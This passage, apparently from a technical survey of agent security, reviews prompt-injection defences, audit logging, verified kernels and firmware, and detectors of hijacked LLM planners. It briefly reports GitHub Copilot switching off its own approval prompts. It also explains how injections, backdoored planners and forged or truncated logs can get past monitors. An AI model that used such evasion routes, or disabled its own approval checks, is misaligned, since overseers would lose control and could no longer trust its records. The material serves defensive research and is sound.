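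The checks add little delay. In a prototype on one desktop computer, they raised the time for a single tool call from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, an increase of 65.9%. They delayed a batch of 50 parallel calls by a similar amount, which was an increase of only 4.4%. The baseline was a direct tool call and excluded the far longer time a language model needs to write one. The paper calls these measurements preliminary. The validator also rejected every record in tests with bypassed decisions and altered events, but the paper says this follows from the construction and does not demonstrate security. Both authors work at AlphaBitCore, Inc., and they thank its engineers for help with the architecture.

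### CaMeL: fixing the program before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, go after the cause of one kind of corruption. Their system, CaMeL, builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two models. One plans and never reads untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds a check of the plan before it runs, describes how CaMeL fits the parts together. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python, and an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the report and D, the program might be:

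```
report = read_file("report")
background = read_file("D")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise", report, background)
send_email(colleague, summary)
```

If the report contains a hidden instruction to send D to an outsider, the quarantined model reads it and may copy it into the summary. But the model cannot call tools, and no statement in the program emails anyone except the colleague.

The interpreter also attaches *capabilities* to every value. In CaMeL these are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it. The summary draws on D, so only people cleared for D may read it. The policy allows the email to the colleague but would block the same text if it were addressed to a supplier. A lunch invitation that uses nothing from D can still go to the supplier, although P1 would forbid sending it.

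*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that if the quarantined model controls no part of the control flow, the agent can make only the calls that the planning model planned without seeing the environment. An injection can still corrupt the values that those calls use. For example, a summary of a report might praise a supplier whom the report criticises, and no tag would show that anything was wrong. *Secure-CUA* (2026) found that manipulated content could cause a CaMeL-style agent that operates graphical interfaces to produce an unwanted effect while its program ran exactly as planned.

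Deciding everything in advance also makes the agent somewhat less useful. The original agent opened D because something in the report made it relevant, whereas CaMeL's planning model has to foresee that need. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction precise by calling a task *data independent* if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data are. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do list" is not data independent, because the calls depend on what the list contains. CaMeL can plan some branches ahead, but it cannot follow a sequence of steps that appears only in untrusted text.

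A smaller practical drawback is that the program has to parse each tool's output before the planning model has been given an example of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add the full output format to every tool description before CaMeL performed reasonably. The paper describes this as a modest job that a developer does once.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended system. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) later reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The tags protect data only when a policy acts on them, so an organisation that wants this protection has to account for that loss of utility too.

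### When the model that writes the program is at fault

CaMeL keeps untrusted text from changing the program, but it doesn't stop a backdoor from making the planning model write a hostile one. The interpreter will then carry out whatever the policies permit, which might include deleting the report or sending the colleague a false summary. Altered memory can also lead the model to write a hostile program if someone loads the agent's old notes into its prompt, where CaMeL treats them as trusted. If the program reads the notes as untrusted data instead, CaMeL quarantines them like any other document.

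The tag checks still apply, because the interpreter runs them no matter who wrote the program. If a hostile program simply emails D to an outsider, the interpreter blocks the email. A more careful program may get past the checks, as Garby and colleagues show with one that handles a customer's account balance. The program first sets a variable to true. If the balance is low, a later line sets the variable to false, and the interpreter marks it as secret. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips that line, so the variable stays true and unmarked. The program then emails an outsider only if the variable is true. The email passes the check, and the outsider learns that the balance is high.

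Garby and colleagues present this as a danger from injected instructions, but under CaMeL those instructions should never reach the model that writes the code. A backdoored planning model is a more plausible source of such a program.

They also found a leak outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary retry loop that does not track tags. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attempt can leak one bit, and repeated attempts can leak the whole secret. CaMeL has no soundness theorem that would rule out such leaks, and its paper leaves formalisation to future work.

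LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every step of a computation passes the labels on. They proved in Lean, a program that checks proofs, that all programs in the language satisfy a form of noninterference suited to random output. The guarantee leaves open only what an outsider can infer from whether the program finishes. It covers programs that a model writes during the run, so a hostile program cannot use branches to leak more than this. The guarantee depends on someone having labelled the secrets, and a programmer can deliberately reclassify data through an explicit construct. Noninterference for secrets also does not stop a program from deleting the report.

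On the banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Attacks succeeded in two of the agent's 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that much of the drop in CaMeL's task completion comes from its particular checks rather than from tracking information, though the evidence is from one suite of one benchmark.

### FIDES: labels for a planner that keeps deciding

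In Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, the planner chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole program in advance. Each piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out their simplest form, in which integrity is either trusted or untrusted and confidentiality is either public or secret. Combined data take the more restrictive label of each kind, so a context with ten trusted messages and one untrusted message is untrusted. A policy engine checks the labels before any consequential call.

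Applied crudely, this would stop most agents soon after they started, because a single email from a stranger would taint every later decision. FIDES avoids the problem by storing a tool result in a variable if the result would change the context's label. The planner sees only the variable's name and can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the planner needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format. For the report, it might ask for a yes or no answer on whether D is needed. An injected line could change that answer but could not add a recipient.

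With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Using GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under the same policies, and using OpenAI's o1, it completed 16% more (both are 2024 models). With the policy checks off, the variables and quarantined queries reduced utility by 6.3%, and practical attacks succeeded again. So the checks provide the security, and the variables help the planner complete tasks under those checks. The 8% and 16% gains are not directly comparable with CaMeL's 77% and 84%, because the 84% is for an undefended system.

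Costa and colleagues assume that the models, system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy. This rules out backdoors and tampering with the agent's configuration, so the remaining threat is prompt injection. That includes text injected into stored notes, provided a tool labels the notes as untrusted when it returns them.

Even for injection, the tracking can enforce only safety properties and *explicit secrecy*, according to Costa and colleagues. Explicit secrecy covers a secret that the agent copies or computes into a message, but not one that only determines which message it sends. The lunch invitation whose day reveals the merger can therefore pass. Garby and colleagues also point to an optional rule in FIDES that lets small values such as yes or no through a policy because each can carry little information. The evaluation left that rule off. With it on, a series of such answers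 could reveal a lot.

### Judging an agent against one that never obeys

A calendar assistant that replies to meeting requests with its user's free times would violate noninterference, even if nobody attacked it. A list of permitted disclosures would fix this, but somebody would have to write one for each task. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) instead asks what an injection discloses beyond what the task already discloses.

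A trusted planner fixes a plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. A model handles the language work within the plan, such as summarising, and may obey instructions in what it reads. The *reference agent* follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. A *leak* is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same content and observes different results. Write Act(*τ*) for the attacker's content in run *τ*, and Obs(*τ*) for what the attacker observes. The agent is *relatively secure* if, for all its runs *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ with

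Act(*τ*₁) = Act(*τ*₂) and Obs(*τ*₁) ≠ Obs(*τ*₂),

the reference has runs *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, with the same secrets and starting memory as *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, such that

Act(*ρ*₁) = Act(*ρ*₂) and Obs(*ρ*₁) ≠ Obs(*ρ*₂).

The attacker's content in the reference runs may differ from the content in the original runs. Suppose an attacker emails the assistant an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. This satisfies the definition, because the reference would have sent the same calendar in answer to a genuine meeting request. If the assistant also reveals a password reset code, it fails the definition, because no email would make the reference reveal that code.

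The freedom to choose different content makes the definition permissive. Suppose the reference reveals only whether a guess at a secret is right, while an injection makes the real agent reveal the secret itself. For any two secrets, some guess makes the reference's outputs differ, so the real agent passes, even though it reveals the whole secret and each run of the reference reveals one bit. The agent fails Dongol's stricter *uniform* version, in which the reference's input may not depend on the secrets.

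The main result is the *fence theorem*. If, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call, then the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The attacker may choose which text the model treats as an instruction, when the model obeys, and how the arguments of the injected call depend on the agent's secrets. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and, for agents that run indefinitely, that the model cannot obey injected instructions forever.

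The proof matches the two agents step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently denies it and the reference agent waits. All other steps are the same in both. Dongol splits the argument into two conditions, one on the agent and one on the monitor. The agent must make extra requests only after reading untrusted content, and by then the monitor must deny all such requests. One proof about a monitor therefore covers every plan. Another theorem shows that limits on what the reference reveals also apply to every relatively secure agent with that reference. For example, if the reference reveals at most the calendar, so does the agent.

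With the fence in place, the agent loses its email tool once it reads the report, so it can't send the summary the employee wants. This failure doesn't violate relative security, because the reference loses the same tool. A monitor that denies every action also satisfies relative security.

Dongol examined less restrictive alternatives on a set of 25 small agents. Letting the employee approve the use of the email tool does not work, because an injected message can use up the approval first. Approving the exact message works against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, but an attacker who can also measure their timing may learn whether a secret equals the approved text.

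An agent that uses CaMeL-style tags to block every value computed from private data is relatively secure, but it also blocks the honest reply. An agent that branches on the quarantined model's answer and sends one of two harmless constants leaks despite the tags, as in the example of the two lunch dates. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values according to the branch that produced them, but Dongol leaves its analysis to future work.

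### Leaks, hijacks and both at once

An injection can also make an agent act without revealing anything. Dongol's other paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, therefore adds *relative integrity*. Each run has a record of its trusted inputs and effects, in order. If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different records, the reference must be able to produce both records, though it may read different untrusted content to do so.

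Suppose an agent is asked to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice says to change the payee to Mallory and the agent obeys, the result satisfies relative integrity, because the reference would also pay Mallory if the invoice simply named her as payee. If the invoice says to pay Mallory as well and the agent obeys, the result violates relative integrity, because the reference makes only one payment whatever the invoice says. Relative integrity therefore limits the agent to results the reference could produce from some invoice, but it doesn't establish that Mallory is owed the money. If the user should pay only known billers, the plan or the monitor has to include that check.

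A system can pass both tests and still be unsafe, because one reference run may reproduce the leak while a different one reproduces the effect. *Relative robustness* requires relative integrity and also requires the same reference runs to reproduce each leak together with its effects. The table shows the results for models of four cases before any fix.

| Case | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
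|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo bill that asks for a second payment | holds | fails | fails |
| EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put user data in an image address | fails | holds | fails |
| GitHub Copilot switching off its own approval prompts | holds | fails | fails |
| Support desk whose model checks a customer's credential | holds | holds | fails |

At the support desk, a quarantined model decides whether an email contains the customer's credential, and the plan releases the order details if it does. An attacker writes that they have already passed the check, and the model accepts the email. The reference also lets people test guesses and sends order details to customers who quote the right credential, so it permits each half of the attack separately. But in the reference, one email works for at most one credential, while the attacker's works for all of them. Dongol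 proved that this desk is relatively robust exactly when its model accepts no email for two different valid credentials.

This failure is realistic. In recorded games of Tensor Trust, where players write prompts to guard accounts, one 18-character input opened 43 accounts that used 36 different access codes. Dongol selected these accounts as examples, so they don't show how often this happens. If ordinary code checks the credential, that fixes this failure whatever the model does, and the desk can still serve honest customers.

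The same step-by-step argument extends the fence theorem to integrity and robustness. Dongol checked the theorems in Isabelle/HOL, another proof-checking program. The first paper's Isabelle code is about 31,600 lines long, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code helped write the proofs in it. Isabelle checks every step of a proof, so a mistake is more likely to be in the definitions, which may not describe a real agent accurately.

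These proofs do not cover an agent that plans again after every tool result, like the one that opened D for background, because it has no fixed plan for a reference to follow. They also require an honest planner, since a backdoored one would give both agents the same hostile plan and the comparison would show no difference. The model inside the plan may obey any instruction, but only on a schedule fixed in advance, so the theorems exclude a model that waits for a particular secret or changes its behaviour after a refusal.

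Memory causes a similar problem. Both agents start with the same memory, so if an attacker changed an address in it last week, the reference agent uses the wrong address too. The proofs also require a fresh session to clear everything the model retains from untrusted text, and an agent with long-term notes may break that condition. The proofs therefore cover prompt injection within a session, but not a corrupt model or most attacks through memory.

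### Programs split across an enclave boundary

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* applies the same comparison to trusted execution environments, also called enclaves. Developers often leave part of a program outside the enclave, where a hostile host can return false values to the part inside. The paper compares this split program with a reference version that runs every function inside the enclave. This is relevant to agents if a monitor runs in an enclave while the planner, or an attacker who used it to take over, controls the rest of the machine.

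In a small example, an enclave holds a table in which the keys 11, 22, 33 and 44 have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. The host, which is the code outside the enclave, suggests which slot to look in. The user asks for key 33, and the host suggests the first slot. If the enclave accepts the suggestion, it answers 1 instead of 3, which the reference never does. If the enclave first checks that the slot holds key 33, and searches the table itself when it doesn't, the host cannot change the answer. In every partition that Dongol proved correct, the enclave either checks a value from the host against data the host cannot change, or does not use the value.

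Dongol proved this for C code, in versions for Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone. For SGX, the host can call back into the enclave while a request is in progress. A version that kept the requested key in a shared variable failed because the second call overwrote the key. For TrustZone, the host can send commands in the wrong order, so the enclave has to track which stage it has reached.

Correct answers alone do not ensure secrecy. In a published attack on Secret Network, whose contracts run in SGX enclaves, the host simulated a confidential transfer and learned from the outcome whether the sender's balance covered the amount. Relative security and relative integrity both allow this attack, because the reference reveals the outcome of a committed transfer and has no effects in an uncommitted one. Only relative robustness rules it out, because no single reference run both reveals the outcome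 and has no effects. Secret Network fixed the problem by releasing the outcome only with proof that the transfer had been published.

The C proofs model what the host may do to the program, but not the processor, the compiler or side channels such as timing. They also allow the program to abort when a check fails, so a host can always stop an enclave from answering.

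## Evidence that the monitor itself can be trusted

The guarantees so far hold only if the decision point is honest. To guard against a compromised one, an organisation can keep records that let outsiders detect false decisions afterwards. It can also build the monitor from components whose code has been proved correct.

### Running the decisions again

Tallam's five-plane architecture lets an auditor check past decisions by running the recorded inputs through the decision procedure again and comparing the results. The procedure has no random element, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. It discards expired permissions, works out which permissions every party in the chain of delegation holds, checks the proposed action against them and applies the policy's rules about the session so far.

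Suppose an agent has read D and an attacker controls its decision point. The agent tries to email a supplier, which P1 forbids, and the decision point allows it. An auditor later re-runs the decision on a clean copy of the software and gets "deny", whereas the record has "allow". The mismatch exposes the compromise, but only after the email has reached the supplier.

The auditor's copy has to be clean, because the attacker's replacement software will reproduce its own false decisions. The audit also misses any bug in the original software, since the auditor's copy contains the same bug.

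A careful attacker would also falsify the inputs. If the record shows a session in which nobody has read D, "allow" is the right answer and an auditor would find nothing wrong. Tallam's record format is open to this attack because it has no field for the session state, which the decision depends on. Its fields hold the delegation chain, the decision, the policy clauses used, reports from the systems that enforced the decision, links to related records and a signature. An auditor would have to rebuild the session state from earlier records, and the attacker may have altered the one showing that D was read.

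The policy has a similar weakness, because the record lists only the clauses that the decision point used. If the decision point leaves out P1 and the auditor evaluates only the listed clauses, the email passes the audit. The auditor therefore needs the whole policy, from a store that the decision point cannot change.

Reports from other systems make this kind of forgery harder. In Tallam's design, the network, identity, endpoint and data systems each sign a report of how they carried out a decision. If the data system reports that it released D at ten o'clock, a record of a clean session at eleven is plainly false. To hide the release, the attacker must also corrupt or suppress that report.

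Tallam adds that the integrity of the records must rest on something outside the decision point. But in the architecture as specified, the decision point signs its records with its own key, so an attacker who controls it can sign false records that pass every signature check. Whoever deploys the architecture has to supply the outside root of trust, which Tallam calls an essential deployment concern. The separate recorder in Rhodes and Kang's design is one way to provide it.

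### Hash chains and the missing last record

A signature can show that a record is unaltered, but not that a neighbouring record is missing. Tallam, like Rhodes and Kang, uses a hash chain to detect missing records. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Contents | Fingerprint of previous record | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read D: allow | none | 7c1e |
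| 2 | Email a supplier: allow | 7c1e | 03af |
| 3 | Email the colleague: allow | 03af | b952 |

If someone deletes record 2, record 3 still cites 03af, but the record now before it has the fingerprint 7c1e, so anyone who checks the chain will notice the break. If someone deletes record 3 instead, records 1 and 2 still fit together. No later record cites its fingerprint, b952, so nothing in the log shows that record 3 existed.

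The remedy is to give an outside auditor a signed note of the latest fingerprint, called the head of the chain. If the note records b952, the auditor will reject a log that ends at 03af. The auditor will also reject a chain that an attacker with the signing key has rewritten from record 2 onwards, because it ends in a different fingerprint.

Tallam tested the chain with and without attestation of its head in 2,000 trials, each of which deleted one random record from a log. The bare chain caught 88.2% of the deletions and missed only deletions of the last record. With attestation, the check caught every deletion.

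The 88.2% detection rate mostly reflects the length of the logs. A bare chain misses a single deletion only if it removes the last record, which a random deletion does with probability 1/*n* in a log of *n* records. A miss rate of 11.8% therefore corresponds to logs of eight or nine records. In a log of 1,000 records, the same test would catch 99.9% of deletions, though the chain would be no more secure. Attackers choose what to delete, and can hide record 2 by removing it and every record after it, which a bare chain never detects. Attestation protects only the records up to the latest note, so if the head is sent out once an hour, an attacker can still remove any records added since it was last sent.

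### What Tallam's other tests establish

The reference implementation's other tests use an honest decision point. In Tallam's model, an agent that receives delegated work holds only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain also holds. Across 5,000 randomly generated chains, the software computed this set correctly every time, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator lacked. In 1,000 simulated workflows, Tallam withheld some records and had the software reconstruct what the agents might have done. The reconstruction never excluded an action that had taken place. Decisions took between 5 and 15 microseconds on average, negligible compared with the time a model needs to write a tool call.

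These results are encouraging about the core software, but the agent and the four enforcing systems were simulated, and no trial put an attacker in control of the decision point. Tallam also says that the architecture's four invariants, such as the rule that no action exceeds the permissions common to its chain, are supported by structural arguments and tests but not by formal proof, and random tests cover only the cases that the generator produces.

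### seL4: isolation beneath the monitor

A decision point needs a lower layer that keeps other programs out of its memory. The best-studied candidate is the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is the smallest core of an operating system that can separate programs and control how they communicate. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), seL4 became the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof of functional correctness in 2009, covering roughly 10,000 lines of C. Functional correctness means the code does only what its specification allows.

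*Secure System Virtualization* (2020) describes the proof as probably the leading work on verifying system software. The proof uses *refinement* in Isabelle/HOL. It relates each state of the C program to a state of an abstract specification, then shows that every step of the code matches a step the specification permits. By induction, this covers every run. Later work, summarised in *It's Time* (2016), extended the proof down to the compiled binary and added proofs that the kernel enforces isolation between programs.

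A program that refines its specification can still leak secrets, because a secret may determine which of the allowed things it does. Ruling this out for seL4 took a further proof, of a property related to noninterference. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that this proof took 27,756 lines for 8,830 lines of C, or about 51 person-months. The result holds for a restricted configuration in which programs run on a fixed schedule and receive no asynchronous interrupts, since the arrival of an interrupt could itself carry information.

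*HYDRA* (2017), a design that uses seL4 to report remotely on a device's software, lists the assumptions behind seL4's correctness proof. The assembly code, boot code and cache management must be correct, and the hardware must meet its specification. Devices that write directly to memory must be switched off or trusted. The proof also assumes that programs cannot learn anything from timing.

Real deployments add to this list. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) runs an access-control scheme on seL4 and acknowledges that its configuration is not the fully verified one, because it includes unverified boot code, device drivers and platform code. It also notes that a proof against a specification cannot show that the specification captures what people wanted.

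seL4 helps an agent monitor meet Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor's own logic is correct. If a programmer forgets that calendar invitations can reach outsiders, the automaton for P1 will be faulty even though seL4 isolates it.

### Arm's confidential computing firmware

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) runs virtual machines called Realms, whose memory cannot be accessed even by the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines on the host. Most of this protection depends on firmware called the Realm Management Monitor. In *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) proved confidentiality and integrity for an early prototype. Confidentiality means nobody else can observe a change that a Realm makes to its private data, and integrity means a Realm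 never observes a change to that data that it did not make.

The hypervisor can still take memory back from a Realm at any time, and the Realm halts if it tries to use that memory. This breaks noninterference, so Li and colleagues instead compared the firmware with an ideal machine. On that machine, each Realm has its own memory and registers, which nothing else can access, and six short rules state when it may share data. The team proved in Coq, another proof checker, that every program gets the same data on the real system as on the ideal machine.

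The full development takes 20,600 lines of Coq for a little over 4,000 lines of firmware, but someone who wants to know what it guarantees has to trust only the 200 or so lines that define the ideal machine. If the much longer specification of the real firmware contained an error that let data escape, the comparison with the ideal machine would fail.

Attempting to prove the firmware correct revealed serious faults. The prototype left old values in the processor's registers when it returned control to the hypervisor, and those values could include a Realm's data. It also let the hypervisor create two pages of memory for the same Realm address and swap one for the other, which violates integrity. A third fault appeared only when the processor reordered two memory operations, as Arm hardware may do.

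Li and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and availability from their proof. They also assume that the software inside a Realm doesn't leak its own secrets. Because the proof doesn't cover availability, a decision point running in a Realm could stop answering at any moment, so the gateway waiting for it has to treat a missing answer as a refusal.

The team ran the prototype firmware on Arm's software model of the processor because CCA hardware did not exist yet. They did not prove the correctness of about 600 lines of start-up assembly or the cryptographic library used for attestation. Columbia Engineering's *New Computing Architecture Protects Sensitive Private Data* notes that each firmware update also requires changes to the proofs. At the time, the researchers were still working on ways to make those changes quickly.

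Later work gives further reasons not to treat one proof as final. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, warn that relying on a single verification tool can leave bugs undiscovered. They ran a different kind of tool, an automatic model checker, on the Realm Management Monitor's source code and identified specification failures. *RealmEye* (2026) places software for inspecting Realms inside the Realm Management Monitor. That may be a good position for an observer, but a proof about the earlier firmware does not cover the added code.

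### Cedar: a verified model and a tested program

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, comes closest to the point where a monitor decides whether to allow an action. An application sends a request to Cedar's engine, which evaluates the policies and returns a decision. According to *Cedar* (2024), the developers modeled the language in Lean and proved properties of the design there. The engine that customers run is a separate program written in Rust.

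*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the developers check the Rust program against the Lean model. In *differential random testing*, they run both on random inputs and compare the outputs. For parts of the Rust program that have no Lean model, they test general properties directly. Even before any testing, the developers found and fixed four bugs while modelling the validator, which checks policies for mistakes, and proving it sound.

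The developers could have written a fast, complete engine in Lean and proved it equivalent to the simple model. But Lean compiles to C, which is not memory-safe, so a bug in the Lean compiler might have created a security hole. They could also have used tools that verify Rust code directly, but those tools would have needed a model closer to Rust's low-level details, which would have been harder to read.

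However, the production engine has no proof. If the engine and the model disagreed on one random input in a trillion, a billion tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the disagreement, but an attacker could read Cedar's open-source code and construct such an input deliberately. For most organisations, I expect errors in the policy to be the larger risk, and Cedar offers help with those that seL4 and CCA do not.

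Its policies translate exactly into logic, so a tool can determine whether an edited set of policies permits anything that the old set did not. An auditor could use this to check whether someone had quietly loosened P1.

Cedar evaluates each request separately, as Tallam notes of authorisation engines of this type, so other software has to supply the memory that P1 requires. Neither the Lean proofs nor the comparison with the Rust engine covers that software.

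### Why a language model has no comparable proof

Some agent monitors use a language model as the decision point, because it can judge the meaning of a message. A proof about such a monitor would have the form given in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026):

∀*w* ∈ *D*: *R*(*M*(*w*)) = 1.

Here *D* is the set of inputs that the proof covers (not the confidential document), *M* is the model and *R* is a test that its output must pass. The first difficulty is that *D* can be very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try them all. To be feasible, a proof has to use the structure in a compact description of *D*, such as a formal grammar, and emails from strangers have no such description.

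Verifiers can also analyze a network's internal computations. Many compute bounds on each layer's outputs for a whole range of inputs at once, and split the range where the bounds are too loose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that measures what these methods can verify. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that an image classifier gives the same label however the pixels change within a small range.

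The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, and its tasks ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. The networks most like language models were far smaller. The two vision transformers, which share the basic architecture of language models, had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and only two or three layers. Their proposers shrank them because transformers are hard to verify. The competition's sentence classifier had about 4,000 parameters and took 30 numbers as input. Current language models have billions of parameters or more.

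*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, estimates that beyond roughly ten million parameters, verifiers either run out of time or produce bounds too loose to be useful, and it classes all current language models as effectively unverifiable. Parameter count is only a rough guide, because a property about one pixel requires much less checking than a property about every pixel. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the main methods so far work only on small networks, but predicts that better bounding methods will make individual properties verifiable for models with billions of parameters.

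Even then, a gap would remain between the proof and the running model, much as it does for seL4. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules on counterexamples in 2026 for this reason. Under the old rules, one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample that was valid only within the permitted rounding tolerance, and both answers could count as correct. The new rules specify which software checks counterexamples, so the verdicts are reproducible, but borderline cases can still depend on which software was chosen. The backdoor survey describes an attack that exploits this gap, in which a malicious compiler inserts a backdoor after someone has proved the original network clean.

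Scale may be an easier problem than specifying correct behaviour. The proofs about seL4, CCA and Cedar compare code with a formal statement of correct behaviour. Nobody has such a statement for "this email reveals nothing about D", so *R* is missing. Verifiers could instead prove that the monitor's answer stays the same when an attacker rewords an email in certain ways, but a monitor that wrongly allows every version would also meet this condition.

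An organisation can still use a language model without making P1 depend on it. If an email leaves only when both the automaton for P1 and the model allow it, P1 holds whatever the model outputs, because the model can only block more emails. A corrupted model could still block legitimate emails, or leak information through which emails it blocks. If the model can also override the automaton's refusals, P1 is only as reliable as the model.

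## Studies of detecting a corrupted planner from its text and behaviour

A corrupted planner may work for hours before it breaks a rule. If a hidden line in the report has redirected the agent, but the agent has only read files so far, the automaton for P1 has nothing to block. A monitor can still look for signs of corruption in what the planner reads, writes and does. It will sometimes be wrong, and how reliable its alarms are depends on how often it errs and how rare corruption is.

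### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000,000 agent sessions, and 100 of them have a corrupted planner. A detector flags 95% of the corrupted sessions and 1% of the clean ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are true. At ten minutes per alarm, analysts would need about 1,680 hours to review them all and find the 95 corrupted sessions.

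The share of alarms that are real is called *precision*. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it as

precision = *π*·TPR / (*π*·TPR + (1 − *π*)·FPR),

where *π* is the share of sessions that are corrupted, TPR is the share of corrupted sessions that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of clean sessions that it flags. When *π* is tiny, the FPR matters most. A perfect detection rate would add only five true alarms here. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only one clean session in about 10,500.

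A second detector with the same error rates can help a great deal if the monitor raises an alarm only when both detectors flag a session.

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent detectors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Second detector repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Second detector always agrees with the first | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

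Independence here means that among clean sessions, a flag from one detector doesn't make a flag from the other more likely, and the same holds among corrupted sessions. Two detectors that run the same language model on the same text are unlikely to be independent. For example, both might flag an email in which the security team quotes a phishing message.

A monitor could instead raise an alarm when either detector flags a session. Two independent detectors would then miss one corrupted session in 400 but raise about 19,900 false alarms. If both detectors miss the same corrupted sessions, they still miss one in 20, so paying for a second detector may not improve detection.

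Low precision matters less if responding to an alarm takes little effort and causes little disruption. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when a developer can have the model generate its action again. An alarm could also switch off external email for the rest of a session. In the example, about 1% of sessions would lose external email. Many organisations could tolerate that, but few could investigate 10,000 employees' sessions by hand.

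### Test sets full of attacks

Published evaluations give little information about detectors' precision in ordinary use. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces. The share of test samples that were attacks or anomalies ranged from 16% to 86% across the evaluations, and no single evaluation varied it.

They then tested their own detectors. One used the names of the tools called and general features of behaviour, such as run length. It ranked a random attacked session above a random clean one 87.9% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If one session in 10,000 were corrupted, the same error rates would produce about 2,500. Precision, the share of alarms that were true, also depended on how many of the clean sessions resembled attacks. It ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% at the 2% attack rate as that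 number varied.

Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on a synthetic benchmark, AgentDrift, and none did better than chance on AgentDojo. Within each benchmark, surface features such as fixed attack phrases separated the attacks from the clean runs, so a detector could score well by learning those features. The ranking of the detectors also reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls in a test used tools from the training data, though a change to the training largely fixed this.

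AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall, transferred better. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It leaves out the tools' outputs, so the injected text never reaches the model directly. On AgentDojo, it ranked attacked runs as more suspicious than clean ones 93% of the time. But with an open model as the judge, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be real at a 2% attack rate.

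Other detectors screen text before the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that the format of the text alone changes their false-alarm rates, so a detector that works well on prose may keep flagging harmless web pages or database responses. Four detectors had almost no false alarms on two agent benchmarks and caught more than half of the injections on each. These detection rates are upper bounds, because the attacks did not adapt to the detectors.

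A memory-poisoning detector in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) failed when the researchers changed the sessions used to measure false alarms. They first used sessions with poisoned memory in which the agent leaked nothing. They then ran 4,360 sessions whose memory held only ordinary facts, such as meeting times, and asked the agent to recall what was relevant and email its team. The detector flagged a session exactly when the agent recalled a memory before sending, which is the normal way to do this task. P1 has a similar form, but it is a rule about one document and does not imply that the planner is corrupt.

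*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Uber has run on its employees' agents for over ten months. It processes more than 10,000 sessions a day. A lightweight screening step passes anything doubtful to a second model, which can inspect a tool's source code and check company policy. On the team's own benchmark, the detector caught 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 benign tasks. That is a good result, but with so few benign tasks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.1% at the 95% confidence level. At Uber's volume, that rate would mean over 100 false alarms a day. Showing that a detector flags fewer than one clean session in 10,500 would take about 31,500 clean sessions with no false alarms.

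### A cryptographic limit on filters

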